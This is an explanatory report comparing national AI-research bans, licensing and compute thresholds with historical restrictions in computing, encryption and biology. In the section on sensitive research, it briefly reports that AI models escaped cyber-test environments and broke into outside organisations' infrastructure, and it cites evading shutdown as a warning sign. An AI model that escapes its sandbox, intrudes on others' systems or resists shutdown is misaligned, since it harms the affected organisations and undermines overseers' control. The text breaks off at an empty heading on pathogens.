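# National bans and permissions for advanced AI research: how countries differ, why some propose prohibition, and where the work is done

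## What counts as a ban on AI research

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training them. Governments have started to regulate it, so far mostly by requiring developers to publish or report information. As far as public reporting shows, no country had enacted a general ban on developing advanced AI by early December 2026, but some legislators want to forbid part of the work. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in Britain and the United States that would outlaw superintelligence, which is roughly AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, though each bill defines it differently.

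The law in force is milder. The European Union and China have binding rules that apply mainly to release, and in the United States the binding rules on developers come from the states. According to Tam's *United States*, the biggest developers in California have had to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. The federal government has relied on promises. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on AI safety, and according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. None of these American measures forbids training a model.

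The nearest thing to an enacted ban is a measure the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed 7–0 on 4 November to prohibit the distribution and deployment of superintelligence within city limits (Askins 2026, *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*). Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed it. She worried about the city's research economy, doubted that the city had the legal authority, and asked how it could enforce the rule without monitoring private digital activity. The council's first chance to override the veto was its 2 December meeting, and an override required six of nine votes.

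Bloomington's measure covered the distribution and deployment of superintelligence but not research, though headlines called it a ban on superintelligence. The city council had passed a separate resolution against research on such systems in the summer. The measure's sponsor, Dave Rollo, conceded in Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026) that the city could not currently enforce it, since experts disagree about where the threshold lies. He hoped hundreds of cities would copy it and force higher legislatures to address the subject. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared it to an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong", with no test for strength. Anyone who drafts a ban on AI research faces the same problem, because they must specify which activity it covers and at what point in a model's life, and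 others must be able to tell when someone has violated it.

### The stages of development

A legal rule can apply to any step in developing, using or releasing an AI model. A developer first buys chips, or rents time on someone else's, and trains a model on them. Its own staff then use the model, often for months, before the company releases it as a product. Some developers also publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, which are for practical purposes the model itself.

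Rules on chips are the most developed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department decides which Chinese firms may buy advanced American chips. The department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, though none had shipped by then. On 16 November it issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from getting around the restrictions by renting chips through data centres in other countries. Such rules don't mention research, but they affect it by limiting the computing power available to laboratories.

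A rule on training forbids the training run itself. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that favours restraint, sets out a detailed version in *The Closing Window* (2026). States would prohibit training runs above a set size, move every large cluster of AI chips into data centres that they can monitor, track the production of new chips, and verify one another's compliance. Barnett argues for acting before a dangerous model exists because governments that wait would have far more hardware to monitor. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train, but only a few to run. Nor could a state convince a rival that it had deleted every copy, since the weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett grants that the gap between the hardware needed to train a model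 and to run it reflects current technology and may narrow.

A law about products does not cover a model that a company keeps in-house and uses to develop the next one. Two American proposals address this internal use. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House of Representatives, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A plan by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

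Rules on release are more familiar. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, another bill that Hashim and colleagues cover, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement alone would leave training lawful. Publishing a model's weights deserves separate treatment because it can't be undone. Anyone can copy the files, alter them and run them where the developer can't monitor their use. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

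### Kinds of restriction

A ban, in the strict sense, is a legal rule that forbids everyone from doing something, with no end date. A moratorium, or pause, ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. Tulsa, Oklahoma, has a moratorium on new data centres. KJRH's *Council extends data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the city council voted on 2 December to extend it to 31 March.

The main American bill combines a permanent ban with a conditional pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026), it would permanently prohibit developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also halt work on lesser systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has a safety review in place.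 Press accounts tend to merge the ban and the pause, as in the title *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). They are worth separating because the length of the pause depends on when its conditions are met. If Congress never funded the department, the pause would continue indefinitely and become hard to distinguish from a ban.

Licensing forbids an activity unless an authority has approved it beforehand. The MONITOR Act would require such approval before a model is released. Sources disagree about whether the United States already has licensing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) describes the federal testing framework as voluntary, while Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write current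 practice into law. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, so outsiders could not check which models it covered or what would happen to a company that declined to take part.

A reporting duty leaves the activity lawful but requires whoever does it to inform the authorities or the public, as California's law on safety frameworks and incidents does. When a state refuses funds, it only declines to pay for work that it still allows, as the US Congress has done since 1996 with research that destroys human embryos. The Sanders–Casar bill goes much further on funding, since it would forbid anyone to finance superintelligence. An export control stops goods, software or computing services from reaching another country, as with the American limits on chip sales to China. For a Chinese laboratory that cannot get the chips elsewhere, those limits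 may in practice resemble a cap on training, even though no Chinese law imposes one.

A research exemption frees research and development from a law's requirements, usually until a product is released. The EU's AI Act, for instance, largely exempts the testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. Two countries with equally strict rules for products can therefore regulate research quite differently.

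Voluntary pledges belong in none of these categories. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called this a very substantial delay in such a close race, but Anthropic chose its length and can end it at any time.

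### Why some AI research is sensitive

Research is called sensitive here when some countries allow it and others restrict it because its results or by-products could cause grave harm. With AI, the most obvious worry is what the finished model can do. Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop another system that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. The clause about modification makes the definition very wide, because it covers models that would be dangerous only after someone changed them. A regulator would have to judge that possibility without seeing it happen.

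Some proposals would restrict automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train other AI systems. When the gains compound, people call it recursive self-improvement. Amodei has asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train successors, so that people have time to examine each model first. The SAFE draft would let CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read that as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Barnett sees the problem as partly one of enforcement, because governments can track the fairly small population of leading human researchers, but doing so becomes much less useful once software can do their job. He also expects companies to be especially tempted by models that can do AI research, because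 their danger is less apparent than that of a model that can, say, help with a weapon.

Safety studies are hard to classify because they can cause the harm they are meant to measure. To learn whether a model can break into computers, an evaluator has to let it try. According to Mondaq (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that models in a test of their cyber capabilities had escaped the test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into the infrastructure of three organisations, after a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the models with internet access.

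A ban on AI systems with dangerous traits might also stop people from finding those traits. According to HK01's summary, the Sanders–Casar bill covers the ownership of systems that show warning signs such as evading shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Read literally, that would apply to a laboratory that keeps such a model only to study it, unless the final text exempts the work.

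### Compute thresholds

Nobody can reliably predict before training how dangerous a model will be. Legislators who want to act at that stage have mostly chosen to regulate by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, because developers can estimate it in advance. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies.

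A rule of thumb gives the figure:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words that it learns from. The 6 comes from counting steps. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which is 2 operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, which adds 4. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those one counts only the fraction.)

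Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

That is below a line at 10^25. Now take 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This model is above 10^25, the threshold at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, but below 10^26, the threshold in a former American reporting rule. Whether its developer has any obligations therefore depends on which threshold a law uses. The smaller model could cross the lower threshold without getting larger if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

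Such a line is attractive because both sides can do the sum beforehand, and an inspector can check the answer against the number of chips and the hours they ran. But the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling as researchers find better training methods. Barnett cites estimates that it shrinks by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Suppose that some worrying ability today takes the 3.8 × 10^25 operations of the larger model. A developer could reach it with less than 10^25 after about 15 months at the slow rate, or about four months at the fast rate. With estimates this far apart, a legislature can't tell whether it has more than a year to revise its law or only a few months.

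It could lower the threshold to keep pace. At a factor of 3, a threshold of 10^25 would have to drop to about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year, and a new run of the 70-billion-parameter model, legal the year before, would exceed it. At a factor of 60, the threshold would have to drop to about 1.7 × 10^23. With each cut, the rule would cover more developers and smaller clusters of chips, and Barnett thinks the approach would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model. The estimates come from years in which nobody restricted the work, so a halt on large runs might slow the trend, but nobody knows by how much.

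Besides using better training methods, developers can get around a limit on training compute in other ways. They are learning to spread one training run across many separate clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring. They can also let a finished model work longer on each problem, which often improves its answers without adding to its training compute.

Barnett proposes restricting research too, especially work that raises general AI capabilities or makes distributed training easier. He thinks some such limits would likely be necessary to hold AI progress back for more than a few months. A compute threshold that is meant to last therefore tends to require a research ban as well, and that ban would cover much of what is now ordinary computer science, such as finding a way to train a model with less compute. To enforce it, Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly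 about their work, but this fails if they move to a country that refuses to cooperate.

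## Early state limits on computing and AI research, 1950 to 1996

Governments restricted computing research long before anyone could train a large model, but they rarely banned it. The Soviet press attacked cybernetics in the early 1950s while the state was paying for computers. Britain lost confidence in AI after 1973 and reduced its support for the research. The United States and its allies imposed legal prohibitions on exports, which mostly left domestic research alone.

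### The Soviet campaign against cybernetics

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, animals and societies. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), popularized it in a 1948 book, and its followers often compared the brain to a digital computer. In May 1950 Boris Agapov, science editor of the Soviet *Literary Gazette*, wrote an article scorning the American fascination with "thinking machines". According to *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015), by the historian Slava Gerovitch, Soviet journalists had a quota of anti-American propaganda to fill, and Agapov knew of Wiener's ideas only from an issue of *Time* magazine. Other writers took his article as a signal from the authorities and repeated its accusations.

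Soviet critics objected to the philosophy of cybernetics but not to computers, according to Gerovitch (2001) in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*. They called cybernetics "mechanistic" because it explained living things and societies as if they were machinery, and "idealistic" because it treated information as something that exists without being material. They also accused capitalists of wanting obedient robots to replace workers who might rebel. Yet they praised the computer as a real technical achievement and had no objection to using it for automation or scientific calculation.

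Newspapers, librarians and censors carried out the campaign without a law against the research. After Agapov's article, ordinary research libraries withdrew Wiener's book, and the Russian translation came out ten years late. In *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, Peters (2012) found no direct evidence that Stalin himself took part. Computer specialists protected their work by changing its vocabulary. They wrote "storage" for "memory", and an editor retitled Claude Shannon's "Mathematical Theory of Communication", the founding paper of information theory, as a statistical theory of electrical signal transmission. A Western technical book could usually appear in Russian within two years if it had a preface denouncing the author's ideological errors.

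Meanwhile the government was rushing to build computers. In January 1950, four months before Agapov's article, a secret decree launched two competing projects to build large high-speed machines. The Institute of Precise Mechanics and Computer Technology in Moscow had 60 people when it opened in 1948, and by April 1952 one of its laboratories alone had almost 150. A separate small team in Kiev finished the MESM in December 1951, which Gerovitch describes as the first working stored-program computer in continental Europe. Mathematicians from the nuclear and missile programmes soon travelled to Kiev to use it.

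Civilian scientists in the Soviet Union got very little computer time. In 1955 the Academy of Sciences opened a nominally civilian computing centre, and a commission recommended reserving at least 20% of the machine time for unclassified work. The commission consisted entirely of defence researchers, who mostly ignored the recommendation. Georgii Grechko, later a cosmonaut, remembered nuclear designers using one machine by day and rocket designers using it by night, with perhaps five minutes left for astronomers. Secrecy also restricted publication. In 1949 Fedor Maiorov submitted what would have been the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers, written entirely from published material. The censors blocked it for two years, and then the Party allowed it to be published only as a classified book.

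Military researchers also led the rehabilitation of cybernetics. Peters describes how Anatoliy Kitov, an army engineer, found Wiener's book in 1952 in the secret library of a computer design bureau and decided that cybernetics was a serious science. He wrote a defence of it with Aleksei Lyapunov, his former teacher, and they recruited Sergei Sobolev, a senior mathematician in the nuclear weapons programme, as a third author. Party officials told them to give public lectures first to prepare people for the article. It appeared in August 1955, in a philosophy journal that had published some of the harshest attacks on cybernetics. By 1961 the Communist Party's programme listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism.

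Soviet computing was behind American computing. In September 1950 Mikhail Lavrent'ev, the director of the Moscow institute, told his staff that the gap was 10 to 15 years. That number can't be literal, since the first American electronic computers were only about five years old and Lavrent'ev was urging his staff to catch up. A secret 1952 report gives a better idea of the gap, counting 3 large digital computers under construction in the Soviet Union, against 11 in operation and 10 more under construction in America. T-invariant's *How the USSR missed the IT revolution* (2023) also dates the lag to the beginning of the industry.

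A press campaign that began in May 1950 can't explain a gap that was already so large in September. The campaign did narrow what people used computers for. Soviet researchers didn't try applying them to economic planning until the late 1950s, and the campaign probably caused some of that delay. But Gerovitch thinks secrecy and security clearances kept civilians out even more effectively than ideology did. The worst failures came later, when cybernetics was in favour. In the 1970s each industrial ministry built its own information system, incompatible with the others, because none wanted to share its data or its power.

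### Britain's Lighthill report

In Britain the dispute was about money. The Science Research Council was the main funder of university science, as McCarthy notes in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. One of its most demanding applicants was the University of Edinburgh, where Donald Michie had started an AI group in 1963. Edinburgh wanted a DEC-10, the computer that most AI researchers in the United States used. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) suggests that the council worried about the cost. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI, for an independent opinion.

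The council published his survey with replies from other scientists as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). Lighthill saw some merit in practical automation, such as machines that read printed characters, and in computer models of the brain and human psychology. He attacked the work that was supposed to connect the two, which he called "Building Robots". This included machines and programs that mimic human abilities in a small artificial world, for instance by playing chess or stacking blocks on a table. He argued that if this work had no good justification, AI was not really a single field and the council had no reason to fund it as one.

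His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program has 30 options at each step of a problem. It faces 30 × 30 = 900 sequences after two steps, and after ten steps it faces:

30^10 ≈ 5.9 × 10^14

A computer that checked a million sequences a second would need nearly 19 years to check them all. A computer ten times faster could not search even one step further in the same time, because each extra step multiplies the work by 30. Lighthill found that programs overcame this limit only when programmers built in a lot of human knowledge about the particular problem. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements and depended on a detailed study of chemistry. He concluded that the hope for general methods had failed.

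Lighthill's argument described the programs he looked at fairly, but it was much weaker as a forecast because it assumed that people would always have to supply the knowledge by hand. For example, he thought the machine reading of handwriting was completely out of reach, and computers now do it routinely. Michie complained that Lighthill was unqualified and had worked too hastily, while the computer scientist Roger Needham broadly agreed with Lighthill. The report was also less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found in the archives that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer.

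AI research remained legal, and anyone with other funding could continue it. But the overview in the online edition of the *Lighthill Report* describes a massive loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, both among British academics and at the council. The next big effort began with a review in September 1982 and became part of the Alvey programme, a government scheme for advanced computing.

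American researchers had an easier time, though the difference is often exaggerated. The Pentagon's research agency kept funding large AI groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, but it also cut some programmes in the mid-1970s. American agencies had already largely stopped funding machine translation after a critical 1966 review by the National Academy of Sciences, which Lighthill cites. Japan, by contrast, launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year government plan to build computers that reason by logic. The project alarmed Britain and the United States into spending more, but it ended without the commercial success its planners had hoped for.

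Some people in Britain thought the report had harmed AI research there. Agar records that in 1982 Needham, who was by then no longer hostile to the field, and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill replied that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by ending quarrels within the university, though he was not a neutral judge. Some evidence supports him. In the 1970s Edinburgh researchers wrote an influential version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic, for the DEC-10, and the Japanese project later took up logic programming as its foundation. But Geoffrey Hinton, who took his doctorate at Edinburgh and became a pioneer of neural networks, left for California after having trouble finding money in Britain. Britain probably lost researchers and years of progress because funds were withdrawn, but it is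 hard to say how many, since AI was disappointing its backers elsewhere too.

### Western controls on computers and encryption

Today's chip controls descend from the export controls that the United States and its allies adopted during the Cold War. From 1950, a committee known as CoCom kept lists of goods that its members agreed not to sell to the Soviet bloc without permission. Members enforced the lists through national laws, and exporters who broke those laws could go to prison. The controls did not restrict what Soviet engineers could build themselves.

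For computers, officials needed a number that separated dangerous machines from ordinary ones. From 1991 they used "composite theoretical performance", which they measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The score of a single processor depended on its speed and on the length of the numbers it handled:

score = millions of operations per second × (1/3 + word length in bits / 96)

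A processor working on 64-bit numbers kept its full speed as its score, since 1/3 + 64/96 = 1, while a 32-bit processor kept two-thirds. In a machine whose processors shared one memory, each processor after the first counted for three-quarters. Four 64-bit processors at 500 million operations a second therefore scored:

500 + 3 × 0.75 × 500 = 1,625 MTOPS

In 1991 the United States classed a computer as a supercomputer if it reached 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and in 1994 it raised the threshold to 1,500. From January 1996 buyers in countries such as Russia and China could get machines of up to 2,000 MTOPS for military use, or 7,000 for civilian use, without an individual export licence. By 2002 the limit had risen to 190,000.

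Officials kept raising the limits because ordinary machines kept passing them. Manufacturers were putting ever faster mass-produced processors into office computers, and a customer could buy a small system and add processors later. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop computer as fast enough to count as a weapon under American export rules. Limits on training compute also go out of date, but officials have to lower them rather than raise them.

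The Soviet Union stayed behind in computing until it collapsed, but CoCom can't have caused the gap, because Lavrent'ev was already lamenting it in CoCom's first year. Controls on hardware also didn't stop ideas from spreading. In 1949 a Soviet mathematics journal published a full outline of how a stored-program computer works, drawn from open Western sources. In the 1970s, as Peters notes, Soviet engineers cloned the architecture of the IBM 360, an American design from the previous decade. Copying finished machines always leaves a country some years behind, and the embargo probably lengthened that delay by making components and factory equipment harder to get. But the Soviet ministries' refusal to cooperate would have held the country back anyway.

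Encryption was harder to control, because the controlled item was often only mathematics or a text file. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition. In the early 1990s companies could easily get permission to export software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found a 40-bit key in eight days by trying possible keys on a network of borrowed computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key would have taken him 65,536 times as long, or more than 1,400 years. In 1998 a machine built for the purpose found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

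Export rules on encryption came closer to a research ban than the limits on computers did, because putting source code on the internet could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government for the right to publish an encryption program he had written, and in April 1996 a federal judge held that source code is speech under the US Constitution. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's less strict control list. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. In 2000 the government dropped most of the remaining limits on retail products.

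Other countries kept pace in encryption. Researchers in Zurich published a strong cipher, IDEA, in 1991, and two programmers in Brisbane, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, wrote a free library that let anyone add full-strength encryption to web software. In 1999 RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, opened an Australian subsidiary and hired them both so that it could sell abroad the encryption products it was not allowed to export from the United States.

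## Bans in genetics, embryo and pathogen research, and where the work went

Biology gives better evidence than computing about the effects of national bans, because governments made different choices about the same research at the same time. In 2002, taking stem cells from a human embryo could lead to prison in Germany, required a licence in Britain, and was legal in most American states but ineligible for federal funding. Researchers have since compared how much work each country produced and, less thoroughly, whether scientists moved.

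### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA from different organisms joined in a laboratory. In the early 1970s Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg's group postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had found an easy way to cut and join DNA, which meant that many laboratories could soon try similar experiments.

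In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would make bacteria resistant to more antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025) describes the pause as self-imposed. It had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows scientists kept to it.

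The moratorium lasted about seven months. On 24 February 1975 some 150 people met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to decide what should replace it. According to Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, most were American scientists, who hoped to make bacteria that could produce insulin but feared they might create new diseases. They agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory (P1) to a sealed one built for the most dangerous germs (P4). For riskier work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

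Institutions that took NIH money had to follow the guidelines. In March 1977 Axel Ullrich and his colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, learned that they had accidentally broken the rules by cloning the rat insulin gene in a carrier that the NIH had only provisionally approved. They gave up that material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

Some local politicians wanted stricter controls. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, halted all work at the two highest containment levels while a panel of residents studied the risks. It lifted the moratorium in February 1977 and allowed the research under the NIH rules with a few additions. Several other local governments passed moratoria, and members of Congress introduced 16 bills over the next few years, none of which became law. Cambridge later became one of the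 world's main centres of biotechnology, so the halt doesn't seem to have done it lasting harm.

Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist, wanted to clone the human insulin gene, which required much stricter containment than the rat version. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he recalls flying to England with students, postdoctoral researchers and all their materials, then driving to Porton Down, a British government site for research on biological weapons, with "a laboratory in a kit". They had one chance, according to the DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene, Walter Gilbert*, but they brought home the rat gene because DNA from their earlier work had contaminated the experiment. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry It Sort of Leaked* (1978) reported that Harvard's biohazards officer then told researchers to clean their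 glassware with acid.

Accounts differ on why Gilbert went to Britain. The Harvard Crimson attributed the trip to looser British regulations, but Gilbert remembers working under much more severe restrictions. Both accounts could be true if Britain let him do the experiment in a high-containment laboratory and he could not get into a suitable one at home. The DNA Learning Center mentions a moratorium, but the general pause had ended more than three years before his trip in the summer of 1978. Gilbert probably went abroad because of a containment rule and a shortage of laboratories.

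That August a young company, Genentech, got bacteria to produce human insulin, beating a team that had crossed the Atlantic to comply with the American guidelines. Genentech's researchers used synthesized genes, as Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* describes. This method avoided the restriction because the guidelines were far less strict about genes that chemists had built from scratch than about genes from human tissue. The guidelines didn't bind private companies anyway.

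European biologists thought the American rules were too strict. In an interview published by EMBO, the European Molecular Biology Organization, a member of its committee on recombinant DNA describes a test by Ken Murray at Porton Down. Murray put a tumour virus into *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice and looked for infection. The committee concluded that the NIH's approach was "just madness". American researchers ran similar tests and also found little danger. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, dates the revision of the guidelines to 1976–78 and the end of the controversy to 1979–81. The restrictions faded because scientists could test the main fear cheaply on mice and found it was exaggerated.

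### Human embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, which makes them useful for studying development and perhaps for replacing damaged tissue. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin was the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells, in 1998. Scientists usually destroy an embryo to get them, and Congress had barred federal funding for such work, so a company, Geron, paid for Thomson's research.

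Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 makes it a crime, with up to three years in prison, to use an embryo for anything other than its own preservation. A second law, passed in 2002, banned importing embryonic stem cells in general but let a government institute approve imports for important research if the cells came from lines created before 1 January 2002. A line is a population of cells that descends from one embryo and keeps dividing in the laboratory. The first approved import came from Israel. German scientists could therefore study stem cells but depended on colleagues in other countries to make them. In 2008 parliament moved the cut-off date to May 2007 and made clear that the criminal penalties applied only to work inside Germany, which relieved scientists who collaborated with foreign laboratories.

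Britain chose to license embryo research. Under a 1990 Act, a public authority approves each project, nobody may grow an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and research without a licence is a crime. In 2001 Parliament widened the permitted purposes to include stem-cell research on serious diseases.

In the United States, President George W. Bush announced on 9 August 2001 that federal grants could pay for research on human embryonic stem cell lines that already existed that day, but not on newer ones. No federal grant had ever supported research on these cells, so his policy opened a source of money as well as restricting it. Bush spoke of more than 60 eligible lines, but Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, counted 21, all grown on mouse cells, which made them awkward for medical use. Private donors and state governments could fund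 whatever state law allowed, but a scientist who also had federal grants had to keep the two kinds of work physically separate. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, quoted in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, was limiting his effort in the field because it took so much time and money from other work. The policy lasted until March 2009.

To measure its effect, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, looked at who cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy. A later paper that cites one of these probably builds on it, so citations from American authors give a rough measure of American follow-up work. For comparison they used papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. It was another exciting discovery of 1998 with American pioneers, and Bush's policy did not apply to it. Their method, which economists call difference-in-differences,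 comes down to a comparison of ratios. If R is the number of American citations divided by the number of foreign ones, then:

effect = (R after / R before, for stem cells) ÷ (R after / R before, for RNA interference)

Suppose that both groups of papers start with 100 American and 100 foreign citations a year. Later the stem-cell papers get 90 American and 200 foreign citations, while the other papers get 180 and 200. R has gone from 1 to 0.45 for stem cells and from 1 to 0.9 for RNA interference:

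0.45 ÷ 0.9 = 0.5

American stem-cell work has shrunk by only 10%, but it is now at half its expected level. The real calculation also adjusts for the year and each paper's age.

Furman and colleagues estimated that American stem-cell research output was 51% below the expected level in 2001 and almost 59% below it in 2002–03. The shortfall averaged 29% over 2004–07, and by 2007 they could no longer distinguish it from zero. The 25 top-ranked universities lost about 33% on average and nearly recovered after 2003, while other American institutions lost 46% and never fully caught up. Harvard, for instance, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. State governments awarded no grants until December 2005, when the recovery was already under way. Foreign partners also helped. Papers by purely American teams fell most, while those written with foreign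 colleagues dropped in 2001 but not afterwards.

Bush's policy can hardly have caused much of the 2001 drop, because he announced it in August and a paper typically takes six months to a year to get from the start of a project to print. Furman and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put stem-cell grants on hold. When they used other kinds of stem-cell research as the comparison instead of RNA interference, they found a clear American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust that comparison because a scientist who gave up on human embryos could easily switch to mouse embryos or adult stem cells, which would have changed the comparison field too.

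A second group got a more cheerful result. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted all 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells that they could find up to 2010 and found no significant overall effect on American research. They compared each country's share of these papers with its share in the neighbouring fields:

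| Country or group | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Britain | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Israel | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Singapore | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Germany | 4% | 8% | 7% |
| Japan | 4% | 9% | 10% |
| All restrictive countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies disagree less than it seems. Vakili and colleagues also found that American research lagged at first, but most of the papers they counted came out after 2003, when it was recovering, so a total for the whole decade can hide the early lag. It may also hide a lasting loss, because Americans had pioneered the field and might have had more than a 34% share without the policy. Even so, a funding limit that left private work legal seems to have delayed American research by several years without stopping it.

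The German law had a larger effect. Germany's share was about half of what its strength in related fields would suggest, and the restrictive countries together had about 40% of their expected share. Part of the shortfall reflects heavy investment in stem cells by Israel and Singapore. Vakili and colleagues also used judgement to sort countries, and their restrictive group includes some where cultural norms held the research back more than the law did. But Germany is strong in biology, and it's hard to see what besides its legislation would have held it back in this area.

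Evidence about people moving is thinner. The best-known case is Roger Pedersen, who left San Francisco for Britain in 2001. He decided to go before Bush announced the policy and blamed political uncertainty. In 2005 Levine surveyed American stem-cell scientists and received 365 usable responses. He found that 34% of laboratory heads thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% in less controversial fields. Working in a state with restrictive laws raised stem-cell scientists' stated likelihood of leaving by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. But when asked what would matter most in choosing a new place, 37% of laboratory heads named the network of collaborators and only 15% named state funding for stem cells. Only about a third of the scientists Levine contacted responded, and those angry about the policy may have been more likely to respond.

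Most of those who expected to move were not planning to emigrate. Judging by the addresses on published papers, the share of moving researchers who went abroad rose slightly in 2003, but the rise was too small to rule out chance. California's stem-cell funding had a clearer effect. After voters there approved $3 billion in November 2004, the share of movers who chose California rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, before falling back to 7%. So few people left the United States probably in part because, even with its restrictions, it had more money to offer than permissive countries did.

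Scientists could collaborate abroad more easily than they could emigrate. Vakili and colleagues found that American stem-cell scientists worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones. In neighbouring fields, the ratio was 1.5. Some foreign governments also saw an opportunity. Interviewees in China, India and Brazil described the field as strategic partly because the United States was hesitating.

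### Pathogens

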